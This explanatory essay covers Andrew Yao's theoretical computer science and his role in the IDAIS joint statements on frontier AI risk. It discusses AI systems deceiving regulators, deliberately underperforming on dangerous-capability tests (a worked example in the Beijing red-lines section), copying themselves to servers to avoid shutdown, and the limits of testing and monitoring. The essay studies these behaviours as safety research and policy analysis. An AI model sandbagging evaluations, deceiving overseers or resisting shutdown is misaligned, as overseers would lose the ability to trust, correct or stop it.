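# Andrew Chi-Chih Yao and the risks of frontier AI

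## Yao's career in computing theory and at Tsinghua

Andrew Chi-Chih Yao (姚期智, born 1946) is a Chinese computer scientist who won the 2000 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work on the theory of computation. He taught at American universities for nearly three decades before moving in 2004 to Tsinghua University in Beijing, where he has trained many of the people who now build AI in China. Since 2023 Yao has warned about the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. That year he, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings of Chinese and Western scientists.

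These warnings centre on loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Alignment means making a system pursue what its designers and users intend. A deceptive system gives people false beliefs about its abilities or likely behaviour, which would make a failure of alignment hard to notice. Misuse is deliberate harm done by people using an AI system, for example in cyberattacks or to make weapons. A red line is an ability that no AI system should have, or an action that none should take, whoever builds it.

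Yao is one of the few people with standing among both audiences that such a warning has to reach. American computer scientists know him as a former colleague at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton, and as a member of the US National Academy of Sciences. He is also China's only Turing Award winner, and he gave up his US citizenship after returning there. President Xi Jinping wrote to him in June 2024 to praise his "unwavering dedication", as Ling reported in *Xi acclaims AI expert Andrew Yao who renounced US citizenship after return*. Yao had written to Xi first, expressing determination to contribute to the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation". Three months after Xi's letter, TIME's *Andrew Yao* (2024) listed him among the hundred most influential people in AI for his effect on Chinese companies and for speaking out on safety.

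Yao won his main honours for cryptography and the study of what computers can do efficiently, work that is not closely related to predicting how a trained neural network will behave. He also works on current AI. His Tsinghua University staff profile, *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao*, lists several recent papers he wrote with younger colleagues on getting language models to reason and prove theorems.

### From physics to computer science

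Yao began as a physicist, earning a doctorate at Harvard in 1972 under Sheldon Glashow, who later won a Nobel Prize. In *A Journey Through Computer Science*, a lecture for the 2021 Kyoto Prize, Yao (2022) recalled that in 1973 he read an early draft of a volume of Donald Knuth's *The Art of Computer Programming*, could not stop thinking about its open problems, and soon quit a research post in physics. He earned a second doctorate from the University of Illinois in 1975, after what the university's *Andrew Chi-chih Yao* calls a record two years. The Kyoto Prize's *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao* lists his next posts as MIT in 1975, Stanford in 1976, Berkeley in 1981, Stanford again in 1982, and Princeton from 1986 to 2004.

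Yao's early papers solved problems that others had set, but from the mid-1970s he preferred to pose new ones, often about what no program could do. One concerned randomised algorithms, which make random choices as they run. In 1977 Yao treated the search for the best such algorithm as a game in which a designer chooses how the algorithm uses randomness and an adversary chooses the input. John von Neumann's minimax theorem then implies that the best randomised algorithm's expected running time on its worst input equals the best non-random algorithm's average running time on the hardest mix of inputs. To show that every randomised algorithm must be slow at some task, a researcher therefore only needs to find one mix of inputs that is hard enough.

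In 1979 Yao founded the study of communication complexity, the fewest bits two people must exchange to compute something when each holds part of the data. If each holds an n-bit number, they need two bits to learn whether the sum is odd or even, but about n bits to learn which number is larger.

### A definition of randomness that covers every test

Yao's work in cryptography gives the clearest illustration of a theoretical guarantee, which is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property in every case covered by stated assumptions. Pseudorandom numbers are a good example. A computer produces them by using a fixed rule to stretch a short random seed into a long string of bits that should look like coin tosses.

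Engineers used to check such a generator with a few statistical tests, such as counting the zeros and ones or measuring the longest run. The prize announcement, *Princeton University's Andrew Chi Chih Yao Wins the ACM's 2000 A. M. Turing Award* (2001), described the quality of a generator before Yao's work as "an empirical opinion". A generator could pass every known test and still fail a new one, so these tests could not show that it was safe for cryptography, where the attacker chooses the test.

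In 1982 Yao proposed to count as a test any efficient program that reads a string and outputs 0 or 1. "Efficient" means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A generator G passes if, for every efficient test T,

|Pr[T(G(seed)) = 1] − Pr[T(coin tosses) = 1]| is negligible,

where "negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/k as the seed length k grows.

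Nobody can check the definition by running every efficient program, but Yao showed that it is equivalent to a simpler condition from Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali, the next-bit test. A generator passes this test if no efficient program that has seen the first part of its output can guess the next bit with a chance noticeably above one half. The equivalence is usually dated to 1982, but Reyzin points out in *Pseudorandom Generators*, a set of Boston University course notes, that it does not appear in Yao's paper of that year, where Yao still wondered whether Blum and Micali's generator would pass every test. As Reyzin understands it, Yao found the proof afterwards and never published it.

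A four-bit example shows one half of the proof. Suppose a bad generator tosses three fair coins and then adds a fourth bit, which is 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even. Each bit is 1 half of the time, so checking the positions one by one reveals nothing wrong. But a program given the first three bits can predict the fourth with certainty. This predictor also gives a statistical test, which outputs 1 whenever the prediction is correct. The test outputs 1 on every string from the generator but on only half of all true coin-toss strings, a gap of 0.5.

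The other half shows how to turn a test into a way of predicting bits. Suppose a generator outputs 1,000 bits, and a test outputs 1 on 60 per cent of its strings but on only 50 per cent of true coin-toss strings. Consider mixed strings that take their first i bits from the generator and the rest from coin tosses. As i goes from 0 to 1,000, the test's rate of ones rises from 0.50 to 0.60, so at least one of the thousand steps must raise it by 0.0001 or more. That step changes a single bit from a coin toss to the generator's bit. To predict that bit from the bits before it, a program guesses it at random, tosses coins for everything after it, and runs the test. If the test outputs 1, the program keeps its guess, and otherwise it switches. Its prediction is right with probability at least 0.5001.

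It follows that if no efficient program can guess any bit with a chance of 0.5001, then no efficient test, not even one nobody has thought of yet, can tell the generator from coin tosses by a margin of ten percentage points. Yao built such generators from one-way functions, which are easy to compute and which he assumed are hard to reverse. If somebody finds a fast way to reverse the function, the generator becomes worthless, though the proof remains correct.

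### The millionaires' problem

Yao published a second guarantee in the same year, for two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing anything else about their wealth. Yao could prove the task impossible under the older standard of secrecy, Claude Shannon's information theory, which puts no limit on an eavesdropper's computing power. It becomes possible if each side has only a realistic amount of computing time.

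Yao's method in *Protocols for Secure Computations* handles fortunes of one to ten million. A version with fortunes of one to four million and very small numbers shows how it works. In it, Alice has 2 million and Bob has 3 million. Alice has published a rule for scrambling numbers that anyone can apply but only she can undo.

1. Bob picks a random number, 37, and scrambles it with Alice's rule, which gives 61.
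2. Bob subtracts his wealth and adds one: 61 − 3 + 1 = 59. He sends Alice 59.
3. Alice unscrambles four numbers in a row, 59, 60, 61 and 62, one for each fortune that Bob might have. She gets 24, 84, 37 and 53. One of these is Bob's secret number, but she cannot tell which.
4. Alice divides each by a prime number, 11, and keeps the remainders: 2, 7, 4 and 9.
5. Because she has 2 million, she leaves the first two remainders alone and adds one to each of the others. She sends Bob the prime and the list 2, 7, 5, 10.
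6. Bob has 3 million, so he looks at the third number, which is 5. His own 37 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 11. Alice must have changed that entry, so she has less than he does, and he tells her so.

If Alice had owned 3 or 4 million, the third entry would have stayed at 4, and Bob would have known that she had at least as much as he did. Without the remainders, Bob could scramble each number on the list himself and see which ones Alice had altered.

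Yao also defined "nothing more" precisely. If all fortunes are equally likely at first, Alice, who has 2 million and now knows that Bob has more, should think 3 and 4 million equally likely. Anything that changes those odds is a leak. Yao proved that for every yes-or-no question about two people's private numbers, there is a protocol that keeps the leak below any chosen level, even if a participant does any efficient computation afterwards. Two-digit numbers are not protected, because Bob could quickly scramble all hundred possibilities and find out what the other entries had been. The proof applies to numbers far too long for that.

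The basic theorem assumes that both people follow the protocol, though Bob could lie in the last step. Yao gave a stronger version, in which the chance of cheating without detection can be made as small as one likes. Even then, he pointed out, no protocol can stop Alice from acting from the start as if she had a different fortune. He also proved that for most functions of two n-bit numbers, any private protocol must exchange more than 2^(n/2) bits, whereas n bits are enough without privacy.

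Cryptographers now call this field secure multi-party computation. In the Kyoto lecture, Yao described it as "nearly feasible" for practical work, with uses in finance, data trading and joint drug discovery. It is also relevant to misuse. Yao co-authored a 2024 paper on a system that screens DNA synthesis orders around the world while keeping the orders private.

Goldwasser (2002) argued that cryptography, unlike most applied fields, needs theorems that "provably guarantee" security. Engineers in other fields can often rely on a method that works without a proof, but cryptographers face an adversary who will look for exactly the case that nobody tried. Yao has since said that AI lacks theoretical guarantees, and the two results above show how demanding such guarantees are. Each required an exact definition of the property and a list of what the opponent may do before anybody could prove it.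 A comparable theorem about alignment would have to start from a definition of "what its designers and users intend". In his 2021 Kyoto lecture, Yao called machine learning's feats incredible and said that "the reason for success is still mysterious". He said little else about AI in the lecture and did not mention danger.

### The Yao Class and the institutes

In 2005, at Tsinghua, Yao founded an undergraduate programme in computer science, now known as the Yao Class, which took its first students in 2006. According to Tsinghua University's *About Yao Class*, the aim was to produce graduates to match those of MIT and Stanford. Yao designed the curriculum himself. Courses are in English, and every student spends time at a university abroad.

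The rest of the chronology comes from Tsinghua University. The Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, which Yao heads, opened in 2011 to house computer science and quantum information. An undergraduate AI class followed in 2019 and a quantum information class in 2021, and the university merged both into the Yao Class in 2022. Between 2018 and 2020, Yao also set up four research institutes outside the university's departments, in Nanjing, Xi'an, Beijing and Shanghai. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, founded in 2020, later helped host an IDAIS meeting. Yao's AI textbook for high schools also appeared in 2020.

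Yao's former students have founded some of China's better-known AI companies. All three founders of Megvii, known for facial recognition, came out of the Yao Class, according to a Taiwanese commentary by 陳 (2026), *知彼知己*. Lou Tiancheng of the self-driving car company Pony.ai is also a graduate. A 2022 South China Morning Post profile, *China’s AI ambitions are being propelled by 75-year-old Harvard grad*, put the peak value of start-ups by Yao's students at more than US$12 billion and described a network whose members advise one another and pool capital. Lou and Megvii's Tang Wenbin, for example, advised Hu Yuanming when he founded the graphics company Taichi. The class is part of a larger concentration of talent at Tsinghua, which The Wire China's *Tsinghua's Central Role in China's AI Revolution* (2026) identifies as the institution behind the model developer Zhipu AI.

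These connections give Yao access to people who make decisions about AI in China. They are weaker evidence of what those people think about safety, because Yao taught them computer science, and most of the founders graduated years before he began to warn about frontier AI. In those years he publicly encouraged AI development. In May 2019, the South China Morning Post reported that he saw "a very good opportunity" for China in AI over the following decade or two, and wanted the country to take the lead by training people and doing research.

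Tsinghua established its College of AI on 27 April 2024, six months after the first IDAIS meeting, with Yao as dean. According to Tsinghua University, the college aims to make breakthroughs in the foundations, architecture and future computing models of AI, and to train top researchers. In a speech to its undergraduates in May 2025, Yao said the college should be on a par with MIT and Stanford, the same comparison he had made for the Yao Class twenty years earlier. He also chairs the academic committee of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, a post concerned with rules for AI rather than its development.

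## Joint statements and papers signed by Yao, 2023–2026

Yao signed most of his statements and papers on AI risk jointly with others. He signed the statements of all five IDAIS meetings between October 2023 and April 2026, and he is third among the 25 authors on a *Science* paper about extreme AI risks.

### Ditchley Park, October 2023

Yao and his three co-founders convened the first meeting at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. The non-profit FAR.AI organised it with the Ditchley Foundation and Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, according to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The participants released their statement on 31 October, the day before the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* wrongly places the first dialogue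 at Bletchley. The organisers now call the meeting IDAIS-Oxford, as in FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the statement's full text and lists nineteen signatories. The signatories believed that AI may pose an existential risk "in the coming decades", meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They wrote that misuse was already a problem because people could easily get around the safety filters of existing systems, and that later systems might "escape human control altogether". They also thought that even aligned systems could weaken or displace existing institutions.

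The signatories wanted governments to require registration of every model above some level of capability, including open-source copies and models derived from them. Governments should also monitor large data centres, track accidents and require outside audits of developers. Developers would have to satisfy a regulator beforehand that their systems would not cross certain red lines, which the signatories did not specify. If a system did cross one, its operators would have to shut it down at once, along with all its copies. The signatories also wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit work in at least the same proportion.

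### The paper in Science

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) gives the reasoning that the short statements leave out. It appeared in *Science* in May 2024, but a first version had gone online in the month of the Ditchley meeting.

Bengio and colleagues wrote that companies were racing to build general AI systems that can act and pursue goals by themselves. Spending on training the most advanced models was tripling every year, and the large technology companies had enough cash to make their latest training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger. Each year, chips became 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Multiplied together, the three rates give roughly tenfold growth a year. Bengio and colleagues saw no fundamental reason why progress should stop at human ability, and concluded that people must take seriously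 the possibility that AI will outperform them in many critical fields within this decade or the next.

The paper also argues that nobody knows how to make an AI system reliably follow complex human values. A capable system with an undesirable goal could pursue it by winning people's trust, acquiring money and computing power, and copying itself to other servers so that nobody could switch it off. This could happen even if its developers didn't intend it, though malicious ones might. The paper estimates that only 1 to 3 per cent of publications on AI were about safety.

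The figures are good evidence that the inputs to AI were growing fast. They do not show how much ability each tenfold increase adds, and the authors admitted that they did not know how AI would develop. There were few experiments to cite in 2023, so the claim about control rests on reasoning about what would be useful to a goal-directed system. Their case for acting early therefore depends on the size of the possible loss and on how long safety research and new laws take.

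Their demands were stricter than those made at Ditchley. They again asked companies and public funders to give a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Governments should set up expert agencies, protect whistleblowers and give auditors deep access to models. For exceptionally capable future systems, governments should be ready to license development, to halt it if a model shows worrying abilities, and to require security that can withstand state-backed hackers. Until such laws existed, companies should publish "if-then" commitments, stating which precautions they would take if they found a given dangerous ability in a model.

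### Beijing and the five red lines

The second meeting took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. This time the signatories listed the red lines. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

1. No AI system should be able to make copies of itself, or make itself more capable, unless people have explicitly agreed to it and helped. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts too.
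2. No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
3. No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
4. No system should be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm.
5. No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

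The last item is there because a deceptive model can make tests for the others worthless. Suppose a regulator gives 100 models a set of 100 hacking tasks and bars any model that solves more than 60. Ten of the models can solve 80 tasks, and the other ninety can solve about 20. If every model does its best, the regulator catches all ten. But if the ten can tell that they are being tested and deliberately solve only 20, all 100 models pass. One in ten approved models is then dangerous, the same proportion as before the test, so the regulator has learned nothing. The same trick would work in a test of self-copying or of help with weapons. A high score would still be evidence of danger, since a model cannot fake an ability it lacks, but a regulator has to rely on low scores to approve a model.

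The wording is narrow. A chatbot that flatters its users or misinforms them about history does not cross the fifth line.

To enforce the list, the signatories proposed that each country immediately register models and training runs above a set level of computing power or capability. National regulators would then adopt common requirements, and international auditors would check each country's rules. A country that failed the audit would lose access to foreign markets for its AI, giving even reluctant governments a commercial reason to comply. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines, through "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". The statement also repeated the call to spend a third of research budgets on safety.

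Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio, is among the signatories, but he seems not to have travelled to Beijing. In its *Special Edition* (2025), the Beijing-based consultancy Concordia AI described his trip to that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai as apparently his first visit to China.

### Venice, September 2024

The Beijing signatories listed things AI systems must not do. Six months later, in Venice, participants discussed how governments could detect violations in time and how they should respond. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) contains three proposals.

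One was emergency preparedness. Each country would have an authority able to detect and respond to AI accidents, and an international body would bring these authorities together. They would agree on registration, accident reporting, contingency plans and "tripwires", warning signs that trigger a response agreed in advance.

The most detailed proposal was a safety assurance framework, which added early-warning thresholds at a level of ability where a model might be close to crossing a red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis good enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or release. The signatories considered testing alone insufficient because it gives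 only "a coarse-grained understanding of a model". After release, automatic checks would confirm that the safety case's assumptions still held, and would shut the model down if somebody used it in conditions the case did not cover. Yao's 1982 theorems also depend on their assumptions and guarantee nothing if one fails.

The participants also called for independent research on verification, so that governments could check the claims that developers, and eventually other governments, made about their AI. Possible methods included audits, software that records what developers do, and mechanisms built into AI chips. The methods would have to protect secrets, since neither companies nor states would otherwise agree to be checked. New funds would pay for the research and grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research, a looser demand than the earlier call for a third.

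### Shanghai, July 2025

Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute co-hosted the fourth meeting, from 22 to 25 July 2025, which dealt mainly with deception. The signatories stated that some existing systems show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", whereas signatories of earlier statements had written about loss of control as a future possibility. Concordia AI, whose chief executive took part and signed, saw a greater sense of urgency in this change but found that much of the text repeated earlier statements.

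The signatories asked developers for assurances of safety, governments for red lines that others can verify, and funders for research into systems that are safe by design. They now described the red lines as "behavioral", covering what a system does, whereas most of the Beijing list covered what a system is able to do. Abilities are easier to look for before release, but many useful systems will have dangerous ones, and banning those abilities would also keep the systems from people who defend computer networks.

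### London, April 2026

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua AIR published the statement in English and Chinese on 27 May in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories shifted their focus from deceptive AI systems to people who misuse AI. They forecast that, on current trends, non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year, and said that some damage was now likely. They wrote that frontier systems could already do coding work in hours that takes expert teams weeks, and could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser.

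The signatories had written of "the coming decades" at Ditchley and of "our lifetimes" in Beijing. The London forecast covers one year, until the spring of 2027, and is specific enough to check.

On cyberattacks, the signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of model ability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. During the delay, trusted defenders would get early access to the model and repair the flaws it found. A "legal compact" would make this binding. Delay matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because their release is irreversible. This also makes the Ditchley proposal to shut down every copy of a dangerous system difficult to carry out, since nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

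Biological misuse came second, on what the signatories called a slower timeline. They wrote that in two years frontier systems had gone from well below PhD experts to above them on open-ended questions, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. They asked for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, research by developers into removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data of open-weight models, and early access to risky systems for government evaluators. In July 2025, Yao had already signed the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences*, whose signatories thought that AI-designed pathogens worse than any in nature could be feasible within a few years.

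The London statement still mentions loss of control, but only as one of the "broader set of risks ahead". Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), from Yao's own institute, describes it the same way. The signatories may have been as worried about loss of control as before, despite the change of subject. They were asking the United States and China in particular to coordinate, and two rivals can more easily agree to stop criminals and terrorists than to restrain their own laboratories.

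### Objections to the statements

None of the five statements binds anyone. Their defenders say such meetings serve a different purpose, which diplomats call "track two": people without authority to negotiate prepare the ground for official "track one" talks between governments. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), published on the day of the Ditchley statement, recommends such meetings as a promising way to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Fynn Heide was not a neutral judge, since he had signed the statement and was its press contact. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency further removed from IDAIS, writes in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that unofficial dialogues, such as those at Ditchley and Beijing, informed later official negotiations.

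That is some effect, but well short of enforcement. In September 2025 the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* was still asking governments for an international agreement. A year later, the *Statement on RSI 2026*, from CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, urged governments to limit self-improvement by AI systems, the subject of the first Beijing red line. The London signatories' preference for a legal compact over "voluntary commitments alone" suggests that they had come to see the problem too.

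Vagueness is a more serious fault in a red line, because people have to be able to tell when a system has crossed it. The Beijing text depends on words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious". For example, a trading program that makes its owner rich increases the owner's power, but the text doesn't define when such an increase is undue. The London signatories described systems with formidable hacking abilities without saying whether any had crossed the fourth line.

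The Beijing signatories knew that their red lines needed work, and asked for ways to measure them before there was a real risk of crossing them. Researchers in Shanghai took this up. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang and colleagues, December 2024) proposed a "yellow line" to give early warning before a red one. Its description follows the Venice passage on early-warning thresholds almost phrase by phrase. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory then applied the idea to 18 models from Chinese, American and French developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. It defined a green zone for routine use, a yellow zone that calls for stronger precautions, and a red zone in which development or release must stop.

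Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported that no model was in the red zone, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and the laboratory could not rule out that most were also yellow for biological and chemical risks. Most were green for self-replication and for strategic deception, which includes doing badly in tests on purpose, but some reasoning models were yellow. Newer models tended to score worse on safety in several areas.

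These tests show that researchers can make a red line measurable, but much depends on who draws it. The laboratory called its boundaries preliminary, and some of its scientists signed the Shanghai statement that same month. If some models can hide their abilities, a green result elsewhere is only as reliable as the assumption that the models did not hide them. The results also dated quickly. The laboratory finished testing in July 2025 and found no model over the yellow line for cyberattacks, but nine months later the London signatories called such attacks an imminent threat. Better measurement will not settle every dispute. Dong Ting of Tsinghua argues for verification in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, but thinks it naive to expect verification to take politics out of technology entirely, and counts the placement of red lines among the matters still open to dispute.

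Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, signed in Beijing, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the model developer StepFun, signed in Shanghai. Neither signature obliged a company to register a model, admit an auditor or spend a third of its research budget on safety. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, has since taken a more substantial step, with three of its staff working with five people from Concordia AI on the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It was published in November 2026, two years and eight months after Zhang signed, and Z.AI was the only model developer involved.

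### Yao's part in the texts

Yao accepted the texts he signed, but they do not identify which ideas were his. Several passages are close to his research. The Beijing signatories mentioned mathematical proofs of safety, but Russell's centre at Berkeley, CHAI, also works towards what it calls "provably beneficial systems", so the phrase could as easily have come from Russell. The Venice proposal to check a rival's claims without seeing its secrets resembles Yao's millionaires' problem. The London demand for DNA screening is closer still to his work, since he had co-authored a paper on doing such screening privately. These passages share only their subjects with his research, and other signatories knew those subjects too.

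The Ditchley press release quotes the founders separately. Russell said that developers who cannot show that their systems are safe "cannot build or deploy" them. Yao's remark, the mildest of the four, was that people should "work together as a global community to ensure the safe progress of AI".

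## What Yao has said about AI risk

Yao has discussed AI risk in speeches and interviews, mostly at conferences in China. Journalists and organisers summarised many of his remarks, often in translation, so the wording is not always his. The remarks are still better evidence of what he thinks than the joint statements he signed, because no one else had to agree to them.

### From governance to deception, 2021–2025

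In December 2021 Yao spoke at a Tsinghua forum on how to govern AI in a "balanced and inclusive" way. *Experts advocate international AI cooperation, governance* (Song and Luan, 2021) reports that he said such governance would unlock more of AI's potential and make it more secure. He also named algorithms, computing power and privacy protection as the new directions for AI theory, but the article does not mention catastrophe.

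Eighteen months later, Yao spoke about danger, mainly from people. On 10 June 2023, four months before the Ditchley meeting, he and Stuart Russell held a public dialogue on safety and alignment in Beijing, which Wallstreetcn covered in *Turing Award winner Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023). Russell warned that people could lose control of their future to machines, as gorillas had lost theirs to people. Yao said that machines might try to change human behaviour, then corrected himself, saying that "the owners of machines may want to change the behavior of others" and hide this intention inside complex programs. He thought people needed to solve their own problems before working out how to control AI. He also wanted countries to agree on how to govern AI before an arms race began and before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people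 at most intellectual work.

By July 2024, Yao was listing existential threats among the risks of advanced models. He did so in a keynote on research directions in AI safety at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, an annual event with government backing. The organisers' summary, I-AIIG's *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2024 • Forum on Frontier Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024), lists his other categories as information, physical and "biological intelligence" risks, but doesn't define them. It gives more detail on data security. Yao explained that large models tend to memorise private data, and that research on protecting users from this had barely begun. The headline of Sun (2024), *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder*, comes from another of his remarks at the conference, and the figure is best read as emphasis. Yao also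 said that computing power can now solve problems that used to be unsolvable, and that this makes it more frightening.

In the keynote, Yao named two approaches to a general theory of safety. The first was "Beneficial AGI", a phrase close to Russell's name for systems that serve human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. The second was "Provably Safe AGI", in which a system would come with a mathematical proof that it stays within set limits. Yao called for urgent work on alignment and on ways to evaluate it, and described AI safety as a new academic field that needs basic theory. As a theorist who runs research institutes, he has a professional interest in that conclusion, though it may well be correct.

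Two months later, TIME described him as vocal about future systems that might carry out cyberattacks on their own or help create weapons of mass destruction. Both dangers are on the list of red lines he had signed in Beijing that March, so the magazine may have been crediting Yao with a warning he made with others.

Yao's starkest known warning about AI dates from June 2025: "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." The South China Morning Post published it on 24 June, in an article that also quoted him calling for attention to "existential risks". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) repeats both quotations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, compiled this memo to show that China is willing to coordinate on AI. The memo doesn't include the occasion or the surrounding sentences, which might have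 softened the remark. As quoted, Yao predicted that models will deceive people, whereas most warnings of this kind use "may" or "could".

A month later, in an interview at WAIC, Yao said that AGI was arriving faster than anticipated, and that safety mattered all the more because AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design. According to Jin (2025), in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, Yao said that "several experts" expected AI smarter than people to be hard to control, but did not say whether he was one of them. He expected life to improve for people everywhere if safety governance worked. At the same conference, he also warned of a digital divide if a few countries or companies keep AI development to themselves, according to Zhang (2025), in *Shanghai Kicks Off 2025 WAIC, Spotlighting Innovation, Ethics, and International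 Collaboration*.

### Limits and teammates, July 2026

Yao spoke at several WAIC forums in July 2026, and the fuller reports contain little about danger. China Newsweek's *知名院士，发出警醒* (2026), whose title refers to a wake-up call from a well-known academician, reports his warning about keeping up with AI. Yao said that AI would be very different in five years and that the important question was how people could form better teams with AI tools. He also said that even MIT and Tsinghua might fall behind if their staff and students adapted too slowly. A post on the Chinese portal Sina, 新浪网's *83岁中科院院士姚期智喊话AI治理* (2026), does report that he called for ethical red lines at the conference, but it gets his age wrong by four years, which makes it an unreliable source.

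His speech of 19 July, on the power and limits of AI, came closest to addressing safety. *姚期智：如果未来5-10年量子AI登场，人类将获得全新的认知工具* (胡, 2026) reports that Yao said clarity about AI's theoretical limits was essential to governing it safely. He described AI as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with a large set of data attached. No Turing machine can solve the halting problem, which is to decide for every program whether it will stop or run for ever, and more data does not change that.

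The same theorem limits the people who inspect AI. Suppose a regulator had a checker that could examine any program and correctly determine whether it would ever copy itself to another server. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code. If the checker returns "never", the program copies itself, and if it returns "at some point", the program stops without copying itself. The checker is wrong in both cases, so no such checker can exist. Engineers can still prove things about particular programs, especially those they designed with a proof in mind. That is a reason to build systems for which a proof is possible, instead of hoping to certify whatever training produces.

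Yao's other examples came from cryptography. He said that ElGamal, a scheme for encrypting messages, provably resists attack by any computer system, including AI. Quantum key distribution, which uses the laws of physics to protect keys, can in principle defeat any purely computational attack. However, the ElGamal proof assumes that a certain problem about large numbers is hard, and Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could solve it quickly. Neither method stops an AI system from tricking an employee into handing over a password, so the limits Yao described in 2026 don't rule out the deception he predicted in 2025.

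After the speech, he advised young researchers to treat AI as a partner that can make mistakes and to set up ways to filter those mistakes out. This works well for honest mistakes, which a second check will often catch, but a deceptive AI would put its errors where it expects nobody to look.

### The argument from missing guarantees

Yao's remarks fit together into one argument, though he has not set it out in full in any of them. Nobody can prove how a trained model will behave, and models are becoming more capable faster than he expected. A sufficiently capable model could therefore deceive its testers, who would have no theorem to rule this out. If they trusted it with enough power before they noticed the deception, they might no longer be able to correct it or shut it down.

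The contrast with traditional algorithms is sound. A programmer can prove that a sorting program will put every possible list in order, because people chose each step and "in order" has an exact meaning. A trained network has no such guarantee against deception, because nobody chooses its individual steps or has an exact definition of "does not deceive". In his 2026 speech, Yao drew the same contrast to explain why AI is so powerful. On his account, then, the change that removed the guarantee also made AI successful, because AI now learns from data and no longer depends on researchers to analyse a problem and write the method by hand.

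A missing proof of safety is not evidence of danger. Almost all the software in daily use lacks a proof of correctness, and most of it does little harm. The argument shows that people cannot rule out deception, but not that deception is likely. To conclude that models "will deceive people", Yao needs a further premise about what models tend to do. It could be that training rewards answers people approve of, and that people sometimes approve of a false answer more than a true one. The reports of his remarks do not include this premise or any other that would support the conclusion.

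Testing could fill part of the gap. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, that limit is one in a thousand, so a model that answers a million requests a day could still fail a thousand times a day. Such tests therefore cannot rule out very rare failures. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. The second assumption would be false if the model were deceptive, and running more tests would not solve that problem.

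Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for a method of checking systems mathematically, has made a related criticism of self-driving cars. In an interview, *图灵奖得主希发基思：警惕AI“要挟式”示强，AI闯祸必须对开发者追责* (吴, 2026), he said that the simulated mileage companies publish means little unless they also say which situations, weather and vehicle set-ups the tests covered. A car that performs each manoeuvre safely may not perform them safely in sequence, and just 20 manoeuvres allow 3.2 million sequences of five. Sifakis wants standards for what tests must cover, independent assessors and legal liability for developers. He opposes slowing AI down, which shows that someone can accept Yao's premise about missing guarantees without drawing the most alarming conclusion from it.

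A complete case would therefore need evidence that models deceive the people who oversee them, that they do so more as they become more capable, and that the usual remedies fail. Experiments can provide all of this evidence without a theorem.

### How the predictions have fared

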